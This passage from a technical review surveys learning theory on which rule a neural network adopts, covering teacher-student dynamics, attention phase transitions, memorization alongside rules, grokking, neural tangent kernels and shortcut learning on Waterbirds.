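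Haussler and colleagues' method also applies to other sets of rules, and the outcome can depend strongly on which rule is correct. Suppose each rule answers "yes" when all the inputs on its list are switched on, and "no" otherwise. If the correct rule always answers "yes", its list is empty, and each random example eliminates about half of the inputs that could still be on it. With 1,000 inputs, the learner needs only slightly more than ten examples to eliminate nearly all of them. If the correct rule always answers "no", the guaranteed error falls gradually. In other cases the bound predicts several jumps, and the examples can eliminate a small group of fairly good rules before a much larger group of worse ones, so the learner never goes through a stage of using the fairly good rules.

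All of this assumes that the student can represent the teacher's rule. Sporre (1995), in *Unrealizable Learning in Binary Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, gave the teacher some inputs that the student could not see. If the student sees a fraction g of them, its error is arccos(√g·R)/π, which is above zero even when R = 1. At high temperature, the jump disappears once g falls below about 93%, and the student's error falls smoothly towards its minimum. At low temperature, the jump disappears when only about 1% of the inputs are missing. A sudden change of rule in the idealized model is therefore a poor guide to what happens when the student lacks some of the relevant information.

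### Following the overlaps through training

Counting solutions does not describe how the network changes during training. *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (Saad and Solla, 1995) also uses overlaps, but calculates how gradient descent changes them. The student and teacher are both networks that add up the outputs of a hidden layer of S-shaped units. In online learning, the method used here, the student sees a new random example at every step.

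When the number of inputs N is very large, the random effects of single examples average out and the overlaps change smoothly:

dRᵢₙ/dt = η⟨δᵢyₙ⟩

dQᵢₖ/dt = η⟨δᵢxₖ + δₖxᵢ⟩ + η²⟨δᵢδₖ⟩

Here t is the number of examples divided by N, and η is the learning rate. Rᵢₙ is the overlap of student unit i with teacher unit n, and Qᵢₖ is the overlap of student units i and k. The weighted sums entering student unit i and teacher unit n are xᵢ and yₙ. The correction δᵢ is the difference between the teacher's and the student's output, multiplied by the slope of unit i's response, and the angle brackets now average over inputs. For random inputs, the weighted sums follow a joint normal distribution whose variances and covariances are the overlaps. The right-hand sides and the student's error therefore depend only on the overlaps. With three hidden units in each network, 15 equations describe the training,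 however many weights there are.

The ICLR blog post *A primer on analytical learning dynamics of nonlinear neural networks* derives these equations step by step and notes that the right order parameters for a new problem may not be obvious.

In the example with three units, the error first falls quickly and then stays on a long plateau. On the plateau, the student units are nearly alike, and each points equally towards all three teacher units. For a small learning rate, the equations give an overlap of 0.26 between every student–teacher pair and an error of 0.0203. Tiny differences left over from the starting weights grow until each student unit begins to match one particular teacher unit, which is called *specialization*. The error then falls to zero if the learning rate is small enough. Plateaus last longer when the learning rate is lower or the starting weights are more symmetric. The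 starting weights also determine which student unit matches which teacher unit, but the order of the units doesn't affect the output, so the student learns the same rule in every case.

In *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) proved that the equations become exact as the number of inputs, N, goes to infinity. Over any fixed training time, the expected gap between the actual and predicted overlaps shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, a bounded and smooth response function and a fixed number of hidden units. For networks with 784 inputs, the error in a single training run closely followed the predicted curve.

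Goldt and colleagues also studied students with more hidden units than the teacher. If the labels contain a little noise of variance σ², and only the first layer trains, the final error at a small learning rate is about

(σ²η/2π)(L + M/√3),

where M is the number of teacher units and L the number of extra student units. For a teacher with four units, doubling the student from four to eight makes the error about 2.7 times as large, because the surplus units pick up noise. When both layers of the same kind of network trained, larger students did better instead. Replacing the S-shaped units with ReLU units changed the internal solution as well: student units overlapped with several teacher units and did not specialize. The training algorithm was the same throughout, so it cannot by itself account for which solution the student reached.

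### Larger hidden layers

Online learning assumes an endless supply of new examples, whereas most networks train repeatedly on a fixed set. *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues, 2025) uses the replica method to calculate the error for a fixed set. Its formulas cover many response functions and apply when the hidden layer is large but much smaller than the number of inputs. Hidden units begin to specialize once the ratio of examples to weights is large enough. With ReLU units, this change can be abrupt.

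The formulas describe a typical network drawn from a probability distribution that favours low training error, yet they also predicted the error of networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. This is good evidence that counting solutions can describe real training, at least in this setting, where the student is given the teacher's second-layer weights in advance. In one range, however, specialized solutions dominate but noisy training from a random start would take exponentially long to reach them. A forecast based on the most probable solution would therefore be wrong in that range for any training run of realistic length. To study those solutions, Pérez Ortiz and colleagues had to start the student close to the teacher.

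Other recent calculations consider networks whose hidden layer grows in proportion to the number of inputs. In these calculations, a network with little data learns much as a kernel method does, and it specializes only with more data. This resembles the difference between lazy and rich training, although here the amount of data determines which occurs.

### A second rule or a second test

The classical theory predicts what a network learns from the architecture, the data and the training method, without constants fitted to trained networks. It also doesn't require a list of candidate rules, because every weight setting is a candidate. But it assumes a single teacher and measures error on new inputs from the training distribution, so it predicts whether the student recovers the teacher's rule and how many examples this takes. Random inputs vary in every direction, so enough clean examples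 rule out every alternative the student can represent. Cues that always agree, like the coin and the end of the level in CoinRun, do not occur in this setting.

A single overlap is also not enough to predict how the student will behave on a different kind of input. Suppose a student matches the teacher in every weight on the first half of the inputs, but in only half of the weights on the second half. The overlap is 0.5 and the error on ordinary inputs is 33%. The student makes no errors if the second half of the inputs are set to zero, but is wrong 50% of the time if the first half are set to zero instead. Predicting these results requires a separate overlap for each half, and therefore knowing in advance where to divide the inputs.

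To predict which rule a network will adopt, a theory needs a second candidate rule or a second test distribution. Some recent models include two candidates, such as attending to a word's position or to its meaning, or learning a general rule or memorizing facts. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (Hara and Hino, 2026) adds a second rule in another way. In knowledge distillation, a small network (the student) trains on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). Hara and Hino assume that the teacher is an imperfect version of a "true teacher", whose hidden units all respond to a certain factor in the input that the imperfect teacher ignores.

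Using equations like Saad and Solla's, Hara and Hino prove that the strength of the missing factor does not affect training or how well the student imitates its teacher, because the student sees only the imperfect teacher's outputs, which do not contain the factor. However, the student's error on the true task always increases with the factor's strength. The increase is larger when the true teacher has more hidden units, because the factor pushes them all in the same direction and its effects add up.

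Earlier studies of linear networks found that a student can outperform a teacher whose weights fluctuate around the true ones, because the student averages out these fluctuations. However, averaging cannot restore a factor that never appears in the labels.

The two rules in this model do not both fit the training data, because the true teacher would have labelled the examples differently. The problem is therefore closer to goal misspecification than to goal misgeneralization. Hara and Hino recommend monitoring the gap between the student's error on the true task and its error in imitating the teacher. A large gap indicates a flawed teacher, because a student that is too small would also imitate the teacher badly. Measuring the gap requires some correct answers from a source other than the teacher.

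## Can theory find the point where a network switches rules?

An attention layer in a language model replaces each word in a sentence with a weighted average of all the words. The weights can depend on the words' positions or on their meanings. In *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) calculated which mechanism fits the training data better in a small attention layer, and how this changes with the amount of data.

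### Position or meaning

A sentence in this model has two words, each a list of d random numbers. The student has a single list of d weights, which it uses to compute a score for each word, z₁ for the first and z₂ for the second. In the average that replaces the first word, that word's own share is

1 / (1 + e^(−z₁(z₁ − z₂))),

and the second word gets the rest. Before it computes the scores, the student adds a fixed pattern to the first word and subtracts the same pattern from the second, so that it can tell the positions apart.

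In positional attention, the student's weights respond only to this pattern, so the scores are +c and −c in every sentence. With c = 0.45, the first word always keeps a share of 60%. In semantic attention, the weights ignore the pattern and the share depends on the words themselves. With z₁ = 1, for example, it is 88% when z₂ = −1 but 27% when z₂ = 2.

The teacher mixes the two:

teacher's attention = (1 − ω) × (semantic attention) + ω × (fixed shares).

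In the main example, the fixed shares are 60% for the word itself and 40% for the other word. The semantic part uses a hidden list of weights that the student must learn. The task depends only on meaning when ω is 0 and only on position when ω is 1.

Two order parameters tell the mechanisms apart. One is the overlap θ between the student's weights and the teacher's hidden weights, and the other is the overlap m between the student's weights and the positional pattern. Cui and colleagues let d and the number of training sentences n grow together, with the sample complexity α = n/d fixed. In this limit, they found two solutions that matter:

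- a positional solution, with θ = 0 and m > 0;
- a semantic solution, with θ > 0 and m = 0.

The positional and semantic solutions are both minima of the training loss, which here is the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. The positional minimum is lower until the sample complexity reaches a critical value α_c, above which the semantic minimum is lower. The best solution therefore jumps from positional to semantic, much as the perceptron with ±1 weights jumps to the teacher's rule. The threshold α_c rises as ω increases, because the semantic part of the labels becomes fainter and takes more data to detect.

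Cui and colleagues compared these results with simulations at d = 1,000. For ω = 0.3, the measured overlaps and errors were close to the predicted curves, and for other values of ω the predicted threshold followed the line where the two measured losses crossed. The derivation is not a full proof, because it assumes that a certain algorithm converges. The threshold also depends on the whole set-up, not only the data. It occurred at larger amounts of data when the words were correlated, and also when the two sides of the attention calculation (the "queries" and "keys") had separate weights.

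The attention layer can switch to semantic attention before it outperforms a simpler model. Cui and colleagues also trained a plain 2-by-2 table of shares, which cannot respond to words. In the main example, this table had a lower test error than the attention layer for every α below α_c. The attention layer does worse there because the weights that pick up the positional pattern also react to the words, which adds noise. It outperforms the table only above a second threshold, α_l, which was at least as high as α_c in every setting they tried.

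### Which minimum does training reach?

In their simulations, Cui and colleagues started the student near the positional pattern to reach the positional minimum, and at the teacher's hidden weights, which no real learner would know, to reach the semantic minimum. When they used random starting weights and Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, training could end at either minimum. With larger d, it reached the semantic minimum less often than the positional one, and a considerable number of runs found neither.

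The lowest minimum therefore doesn't reliably predict what training will find. In *Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks*, Arnaboldi, Loureiro and colleagues (2025) analysed random starts directly, for nearly the same task. Their student network trains on each example only once, and its weight vector has a fixed length. At the start, both overlaps are tiny, about 1/√d, and the student is near a saddle point of the loss. Training leaves the saddle in the steepest direction and then usually reaches the minimum in that direction.

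For one choice of the fixed shares, this analysis predicts that training switches from semantic to positional attention at ω ≈ 0.64. In simulations with d = 1,000 and 64 runs, the fraction of runs that ended at the semantic minimum dropped at about that value. At ω = 0.67, the semantic minimum is still lower, but the steepest direction points to the positional minimum, and most runs ended there.

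Some runs avoided this outcome because d was finite. Suppose both overlaps start at about 1/√d and grow exponentially, the semantic one at 90% of the positional one's rate. When the positional overlap reaches about 1, the semantic overlap is about d^(−0.05). This is 0.71 for d = 1,000 and 0.50 for d = 1,000,000, so a start that slightly favours the semantic overlap can reverse the outcome. Arnaboldi and colleagues expect a perfectly sharp switch only as d goes to infinity, and their transition was smoother at d = 100.

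There may also be no abrupt switch. If the teacher adds the positional pattern to the words before it computes its attention, instead of mixing two finished sets of shares, the best solution moves smoothly from semantic to positional as ω increases. The student's architecture makes a similar difference in *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), which calculates how a layer learns to copy as its training set grows. A layer with standard softmax attention jumps straight to copying, while one with linear attention first learns to pool information from the context and then shifts gradually to copying.

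In another solvable model, random starts do find the best solution. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) trained a layer with several attention heads, each computing its own weighted average, to pick out the one informative word in a sequence. One version of the task has two signals. The first is the same in every sequence, so identical heads can use it, while the second flips its sign at random and is useful only if the heads specialize. Below a critical sample complexity the heads use only the constant signal, and above it they specialize, one for each sign. In a version with several fluctuating signals of different strengths, the heads learn the strongest first and need more data for each weaker one.

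Simulations from ten random starts matched these predictions, probably because the overlaps grow continuously from zero at each threshold, so training doesn't have to jump between two distant minima. Catteau and colleagues also trained small versions of the language model BERT on datasets of different sizes. Attention heads that track grammatical relations appeared abruptly over a certain range of sizes. The theory did not predict that range, so the agreement with BERT is only qualitative.

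### Learning a rule and its exceptions

A network can also combine a general rule with memorized exceptions, just as an English speaker forms "jumped" by rule but knows "went" by heart. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) study this in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, using a teacher perceptron that labels a fraction 1 − ε of the training examples. The remaining fraction ε are "facts" with random labels. Nothing in the student's training data marks which examples are facts.

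The facts look exactly like label noise to the student, and only the scoring differs. The generalization error is the share of new inputs on which the student disagrees with the teacher's rule, and the memorization error is the share of facts it gets wrong. A student that guesses has an error of 50% on both measures.

A linear student with the teacher's own weights would apply the rule perfectly but get half of the facts wrong. It has no spare capacity for exceptions, so it can store them only by bending the rule. Students that use a kernel have more room. Such a student predicts a label by comparing the new input with every training example and adding up their contributions, weighted by similarity. Farné and colleagues show that for random inputs with very many dimensions, only two numbers about the kernel matter. If ρ is the normalized inner product of two inputs, the kernel behaves like

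K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ².

For two different random inputs, ρ is close to zero and ρ² is negligible. For an input compared with itself, ρ is 1, so the squared term has its full weight. The linear term therefore extends the rule to new inputs, while the squared term allows each training example to be memorized with almost no effect on other inputs.

Regularization, the penalty on large weights, interacts with this memory in a simple way. With squared error, the contributions a of the training examples solve (K + λI)a = y, where y is the list of labels, I the identity matrix and λ the strength of the penalty. Both μ⋆² and λ add to the diagonal of the matrix, so predictions on new inputs depend only on their sum, relative to μ₁². But on a training example the output differs from the label by λa, so the student reproduces every fact only if λ is close to zero. According to Farné and colleagues' formula,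 generalization is best when

μ⋆² + λ = μ₁² (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1).

If μ⋆² alone equals the right-hand side, the best λ is practically zero, and the student learns the rule as well as this method can while storing every fact. If μ⋆² is smaller, the best generalization requires a positive λ, and the student fails to store some facts. If μ⋆² is larger, the student stores every fact but learns the rule less well.

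The results below are solutions to the equations for ε = 0.1 and about 2.2 examples per input dimension. Each named function is the activation of a very wide network with a fixed random first layer, and each such network corresponds to a kernel.

| Student | μ⋆²/μ₁² | Generalization error with all facts stored | Facts wrong at the best generalization error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | cannot store all | 24% |
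| erf (S-shaped) | 0.09 | 22.1% | 17% |
| ReLU | 0.36 | 21.2% | 1.3% |
| Sign | 0.57 | 21.0% | under 0.001% |
| Best kernel | 0.94 | 20.8% | 0% |

With λ tuned for generalization, all five students have the same error on new inputs, 20.8%, so this error can't show whether a student remembers all its facts or has forgotten a quarter of them. The best possible method, which uses knowledge of how the data were generated, would have an error of 20.1%. The best kernel also depends on the data. If half of the labels are facts, μ⋆²/μ₁² should be about 5.3.

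The balance between rule and facts shifts gradually here, with no critical point at which the student abandons the rule. It also depends on the error measure. With the hinge loss, which stops penalizing an example once the student classifies it correctly by a clear margin, Farné and colleagues found no kernel that both stores every fact and reaches the lowest achievable generalization error. With squared error and a fixed share of facts, the generalization error eventually shrinks like 1/√α for any kernel and λ, so halving it takes four times as much data, while the error of the best possible method shrinks like 1/α.

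To test the theory on images, Farné and colleagues used photographs of cats and dogs as the examples that follow a rule and gave random labels to photographs of cars. Students with a fixed kernel showed a similar trade-off, but the theory did not predict its numerical values, because performance on real images depends on more than two properties of the kernel. The researchers then trained convolutional networks, which learn their own features, on 6,144 images, including 1,228 randomly labelled cars. After training, they froze the features and refitted only the last layer with different values of λ. In a four-layer network, the value of λ that gave the lowest test error also reproduced the random label of every car. A two-layer network still showed some of the trade-off. The theory covers only fixed features, so it doesn't explain how training produced features that support both learning the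 rule and memorizing the random labels.

### A late jump without a new rule

Sometimes a network fits its training data early but performs badly on new inputs until much later, when its test accuracy rises sharply. Researchers call this *grokking* and first reported it in a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained on algorithmic tasks. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2024), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, show that the same curve can arise without a switch from memorization to a general rule.

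Their student and teacher are both linear, and the student's weights approach the teacher's steadily throughout training. In a finite training set, the inputs vary less in some directions than in others, and the student corrects its errors in those directions slowly. Such errors hardly affect the training loss but count fully on new inputs, which vary equally in all directions. The test loss therefore lags behind. If r is the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples, and r is below 1, then late in training

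test loss ≈ training loss / (1 − √r)².

For r = 0.9, the test loss is about 380 times the training loss. Levi and colleagues count a prediction as correct if its squared error is below a cutoff. Both losses fall smoothly, but the training loss gets below the cutoff much earlier, and each accuracy rises steeply when its loss does. For a very strict cutoff and a learning rate η, the delay between the two rises is about

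ln(1/(1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²)

training steps. With η = 0.01, this is about 41 steps for r = 0.1 and 56,000 steps for r = 0.9. Nothing happens to the student at the moment of the jump, and a different cutoff would move it.

Levi and colleagues say this is not a general theory of grokking. Other networks that grok develop special weight structures that a linear student cannot. But their example shows that a sudden rise in accuracy is weak evidence that a network has changed rules. The overlaps θ and m are better evidence because they directly measure which mechanism the student uses.

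### Applying the four tests

The calculated thresholds and error rates for attention and for rules and facts are real advance predictions, with no constants fitted to trained networks.

However, the researchers who built the models chose the candidate mechanisms themselves. Cui and colleagues could choose θ and m because they knew the teacher's hidden weights and the positional pattern. The equations can show which of these directions the student follows, but a student that relied on something else would only show little overlap with either. The systems are also small and artificial, with normally distributed inputs and, in the positional-semantic model, one layer and two-word sentences.

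The forecasts on disagreements are easier to check here than in CoinRun, because positional and semantic attention give different outputs on most sentences, including those in the training set, and about half of the facts contradict the teacher's rule. But the training data therefore favour one solution over another, which the original CoinRun levels did not.

A counting task that Cui and colleagues tried is more like CoinRun in this respect. A small transformer takes in 15 letters and outputs, for each one, how often it occurs in the sequence. In one solution, the attention hardly depends on the letters, and a later layer does the counting. In the other, attention is stronger between identical letters. Both solutions reach nearly 100% accuracy on new sequences. Cui and colleagues produced each one by holding some of the weights at zero during training, and each largely persisted when they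 let those weights change and trained further. Their theory doesn't cover this network, so it can't predict which solution ordinary training would produce.

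## Can theory foresee which shortcut a network will take?

In Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures used to test image classifiers, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. A network can therefore classify most of the pictures correctly from the background alone. Researchers call the background a *shortcut* feature and the bird the *core* feature. To predict which one a network will use, a theory has to rank features by how easily that network learns them. For very wide networks, such a ranking exists before training starts.

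### The neural tangent kernel

When a training step corrects a network's output on one input, its outputs on other inputs change too. If the step is small, an error on the input x′ changes the output on x in proportion to

K(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂w)(∂f(x′)/∂w),

where f is the network's output and the sum runs over all its weights w. The function K is the *neural tangent kernel*, or NTK. It usually changes during training. But in a very wide network in lazy training, no weight moves far enough to alter it, and different random starting weights give practically the same K. As Simon (2021) explains in *A first-principles theory of neural network generalization*, such a network, trained until its squared error is zero, always ends at

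f(x) = K(x, D) K(D, D)⁻¹ y,

where D stands for the training inputs and y for their labels. This is regression with a fixed kernel. It gives an answer on every input, including those where data-consistent rules disagree. According to Simon, real networks often come close to this limit at widths of only a few hundred units.

To find out what the network learns first, we can break the target rule down into the kernel's *eigenfunctions*. An eigenfunction φ is a pattern of outputs that keeps its shape when the kernel averages it over the training distribution:

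average over x′ of K(x, x′)φ(x′) = λφ(x).

If an eigenfunction has eigenvalue λ, the part of it that the network has not yet learned shrinks during training in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is the training time. The network therefore learns eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues first.

Adding data has a similar effect. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, derive the share of each eigenfunction that the network learns from n examples:

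share learned = λ / (λ + κ).

The constant κ is the same for all eigenfunctions and falls as n grows. If there is no penalty on large weights, κ takes the value at which all the shares add up to exactly n. For example, if ten eigenfunctions have an eigenvalue of 1 and a thousand have an eigenvalue of 0.001, the formula gives these results:

| Examples n | κ | Share learned of each strong eigenfunction | Share learned of each weak eigenfunction |
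|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 73% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 0.010 | 99% | 9% |
| 500 | 0.001 | 99.9% | 49% |

Simon and colleagues prove that the shares add up to n. Their derivation of the individual shares is not rigorous, because it treats the eigenfunctions as independent, normally distributed variables. But the formula's predictions closely matched experimental results from networks with four hidden layers of 500 units, both on artificial inputs and on pairs of classes from two standard image collections.

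### Forecasts on real images

Finding the eigenvalues for real images used to require a huge table of similarities between images. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, replace this table with a formula. They describe the images by the directions in which they vary, with variances γ₁, γ₂ and so on. The eigenfunctions are then approximately products of polynomials, one for each direction, and a product with degree α₁ in the first direction, α₂ in the second and so on has the eigenvalue

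λ = c_k · γ₁^α₁ · γ₂^α₂ ⋯,

where k is the total degree and c_k depends on the kernel and the typical size of the inputs. For a Gaussian kernel of width 6, c_k is proportional to 1/36ᵏ. If the variance is 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another, a linear pattern in the first direction has a relative eigenvalue of 0.111, a quadratic pattern in the first direction 0.012, and a linear pattern in the second direction 0.007. This kernel therefore learns a curved pattern along the strong direction before a straight one along the weak direction.

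Karkada and colleagues used this formula to predict accurately how the test error falls as the training set grows, for tasks such as telling vehicles from animals or even house numbers from odd ones. They fitted no constants to trained models, but they needed labelled images to measure how much of each polynomial the true labels contain. The formula works when the data are close enough to a normal distribution, which was true of three collections of colour images but less so of handwritten digits and a table of mushroom characteristics.

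Networks that reshape their features also learned the polynomials in the predicted order, but the time to learn a pattern with eigenvalue λ grew only like 1/√λ, rather than 1/λ as in lazy training. So a pattern with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller would take 10 times as long to learn, rather than 100 times.

These learning curves measure error on fresh samples, which cannot distinguish between rules that fit the data equally well. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) extends the theory to a problem with two known rules and a second test distribution. Each input contains several solved examples of a hidden linear task, followed by a question. The training data include a limited set of tasks. A model can memorize these tasks and pick the one that best fits the examples, or it can estimate the task from the examples each time. Memorizing gives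 the lowest error on the training tasks, while estimating gives the lowest error on new ones.

The eigenfunctions are again approximately polynomials, and the generalizing rule is roughly the part of the memorizing rule up to degree three. A kernel model should therefore learn the generalizing rule first, then lose it as it adds higher-degree terms. Networks with fixed random features did this. In one experiment, their error on new tasks fell as they learned the degree-three term, then rose after about ten million inputs.

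The memorizing terms depend on how far the set of training tasks departs from a normal distribution. Turnbull and Simon used this to predict the behaviour of 12-layer transformers, which do learn features. They trained each transformer on 256 tasks but varied the tasks' fourth cumulant, which reflects how heavy a distribution's tails are. Transformers trained on ordinary random tasks began to memorize. Reducing the cumulant to 30% of its usual value delayed this, and at zero the transformer kept generalizing throughout training. The theory predicted the order of these three outcomes, but not when each transformer would switch.

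### Predictivity and availability

Simon and colleagues suggested in 2021 that their formulas could help researchers study whether a kernel learns a desired function or an undesirable but simpler one. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues examined a choice of this kind by separately varying a feature's *predictivity* (how reliably it indicates the label) and its *availability* (how easily the network can extract it).

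Hermann and colleagues generate each artificial input from two hidden numbers, one for the shortcut and one for the core feature. Both numbers tend to be positive in one class and negative in the other, and a feature's predictivity is the share of inputs on which its sign matches the label. The researchers multiply each number by an amplification factor, place it along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and add the two resulting vectors. The feature with the larger amplification factor is more available.

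In a key setting, the core feature has a predictivity of 0.9 and the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85, but the shortcut is amplified 64 times as much. The training data contain evidence against the shortcut. With the correlation Hermann and colleagues chose, the features disagree on about 15% of inputs, and the core feature is right about two thirds of the time when they do. The optimal classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut, however much either is amplified.

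Hermann and colleagues tested each trained network on a grid of 900 inputs covering all combinations of the two features. They define *shortcut bias* as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal classifier's reliance on it, on a scale from −1 to +1. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks preferred the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive, and one such network had a bias of 0.53. In the setting with the ratio of 64, deeper networks had a larger bias. With both predictivities at 0.9 and a ratio of 32, networks with ReLU or tanh units had a larger bias than linear ones.

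The results were similar for ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on images containing a circle and a square. The circle's colour was the shortcut feature and the square's colour was the core feature. When the two colours were equally predictive, enlarging the circle relative to the square increased the network's bias towards the circle's colour. At a size ratio of 4, the network was biased towards the circle's colour even when it was less predictive than the square's.

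Hermann and colleagues also derive a result from the NTK of a two-layer network. They calculate how strongly the network's predictions respond when one feature is rescaled, and compare the two features. In a linear network the responses are always equal. In a ReLU network the difference between them has the same sign as

a_s²μ_s² − a_c²μ_c²,

where a is a feature's amplification, μ is its average size within a class, which rises with predictivity, and s and c stand for shortcut and core. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, the ReLU network should respond more to the shortcut once its amplification is more than 1.24 times that of the core feature.

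This theorem is weaker evidence than the experiments. It replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and assumes little variation within each class, and even then the two features differ only in the ninth derivative of the response. A linear network can also still favour one feature under the theorem's assumptions. Such a network has a single eigenfunction, so rescaling a feature changes only the size of its output, but this eigenfunction weights each feature by a²μ. On inputs where the features conflict, the network would therefore still tend to follow the more amplified one, just as the plain learner with the weights (0.4, 0.2) favoured the larger input. The linear networks in the experiments were almost unbiased, probably because the features varied enough in the training data to determine both weights.

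On Waterbirds, ResNet-18 relied on the background much more than the background's predictivity justified. Enlarging the birds, or removing patches or colour from the background, made the network more accurate on birds whose background didn't match their type. Hermann and colleagues inferred from the trained networks that the background was more available than the bird. Forecasting the shortcut would need a way to measure availability before training.

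### Measuring availability with the kernel

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, propose such a measure. If g is a list of labels for a sample of images and K is the table of NTK values between them, the availability of g is

gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖).

It is high if the labels line up with the eigenvectors of K that have the largest eigenvalues, which the network learns fastest.

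To explain why shortcuts have high availability, Lim and colleagues analyse a linear network whose inputs form clusters. Most images belong to large clusters in which the shortcut agrees with the label. Large clusters produce large eigenvalues if their centres are about equally far from the origin. If the centres also lie at right angles to each other, the trained network gives a cluster's direction the weight

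πm / (v + πm²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from the origin, and v is the average variance within clusters. For m = 1 and v = 1, a cluster with 40% of the data gets a weight of 0.29 and one with 10% gets 0.09. For v = 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.91. A large cluster therefore keeps a big advantage after training only if the images within clusters vary considerably.

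Lim and colleagues then measured availability in a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On Waterbirds and on a collection of faces, the shortcut labels had higher availability than the true labels. For Waterbirds, the difference was about 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 1. However, the researchers found the shortcut labels by inspecting the trained network's answers for each combination of bird and background. The resulting rule, "waterbird only if a waterbird is in front of water", matched about 83% of the network's test answers, while the true labels matched about 82%. The experiment therefore explains an outcome that was already known, and the margin is small. Researchers could calculate the kernel before training, but they would still have to propose the labels to compare.

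The paper also reports cases where the measure fails. Moving a cluster's centre away from the origin increases its eigenvalue but can reduce its final weight, so the feature with the largest eigenvalue may not have the most influence after training. In another experiment, a ResNet-18 was trained from scratch to classify Waterbirds images with smaller birds. Its test answers ended up closer to the background labels than to the true ones, although the background labels had lower availability throughout. The network had first learned to answer "landbird" every time, because most training images show landbirds. This raised the availability of the true labels, which resemble that constant answer more than the background labels do.

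Earlier training can also reverse which label has higher availability. On images of mostly dark cats and bright dogs, a ResNet-18 trained from random weights relied on a label based partly on colour, which had higher availability both early and late in training. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, which contains dogs and cats, relied more on the true labels, which had higher availability in that network. A forecast for a pretrained network therefore needs that network's own kernel, which the architecture and the new data alone do not determine.

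### New combinations of familiar parts

Kernel theory can also limit which rules are possible without anyone proposing candidates first. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, by Lippl and Stachenfeld, does this for inputs made of separate parts, such as a colour and a shape. It assumes that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. A kernel model's output for a new combination must then be a sum of values, one for each part and each partial combination that occurred in training.

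If the inputs have two parts, a kernel model's answer on a new pair is f₁(first part) + f₂(second part), which is why kernel models fail at transitive equivalence. Suppose A and C belong to one group, D and F belong to another, and the pairs AC, DF, AF and DC are all new. The model should give positive answers for AC and DF, which match, and negative answers for AF and DC, which don't. But the answers for AC and DF sum to f₁(A) + f₂(C) + f₁(D) + f₂(F), and so do the answers for AF and DC, so the first two answers can't both be positive while the other two are both negative.

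Even when a sum of values can express the right rule, the model may not find it. One failure is *memorization leak*, in which the model stores part of each training answer under the exact combination, where it is no help on new combinations. Lippl and Stachenfeld calculate the effect for a task in which each part has a hidden number and the model has to add the two numbers. The training set contains every pair that includes at least one of p chosen numbers. If both the chosen numbers and all the numbers average zero, the model's answers on new pairs equal the correct sums multiplied by

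m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S),

where S is the share of the model's internal representation devoted to each single part. The remaining share, 1 − 2S, represents the exact pair. For S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is 0.67, so the model answers 4 when the correct sum is 6. With p = 5, m rises to 0.91.

The other failure is a shortcut. In this task, each input has a context and two features, and the context determines which feature gives the correct category. The hardest version excludes from training every input whose first feature indicates category 2 and whose second indicates category 1. The context alone then predicts the correct label for two thirds of the training examples, but the wrong label for every excluded input. A kernel model got either all or none of the excluded inputs right, depending on its depth and type of units.

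Lippl and Stachenfeld tested these predictions on convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers, using inputs made from pictures of digits or objects. The networks' answers to new addition problems were too small by a roughly constant factor, and larger training sets generally reduced this error. In the context task, the networks did better than chance on the two easier versions and worse than chance on the hardest, as the theory predicted. The theory can therefore forecast the kind of failure on inputs where the rules disagree, but it gives no error bounds for deep networks.

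### What a fixed kernel leaves out

A fixed kernel has the same eigenfunctions whatever the labels are. Suppose each input is a list of 100 values of +1 or −1, and the label is the product of two of them, a task known as XOR. The NTK of a fully connected network treats all positions alike, so all 4,950 products of two values have the same eigenvalue and the network learns the same share of each. These shares add up to at most the number of training examples, so learning half of the correct product takes at least 2,475 examples. A network that learns features can strengthen its connections to the two relevant positions, which can greatly reduce the number of examples it needs.

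Learning features can also change which rules are possible. Networks in the rich regime solved transitive equivalence, although trained deep networks still failed on addition and context in the same ways as the kernel models. We cannot tell from the kernel theory alone which of its predictions will hold after training, because that depends on how training changes the kernel.

A network that learns features can still take shortcuts. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, learns the shortcut first in a version of the XOR task. The paper nonetheless describes feature learning as a profound advantage of neural networks over kernel methods, including the NTK.

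## What do networks do on combinations they never saw?

Suppose a network trains on the XOR task, with the product x₁x₂ as the label, and sees every combination of inputs except x₁ = x₂ = −1. On these data x₁x₂ always equals x₁ + x₂ − 1, so either formula fits perfectly. On the missing combination, x₁x₂ is +1 but x₁ + x₂ − 1 is −3.

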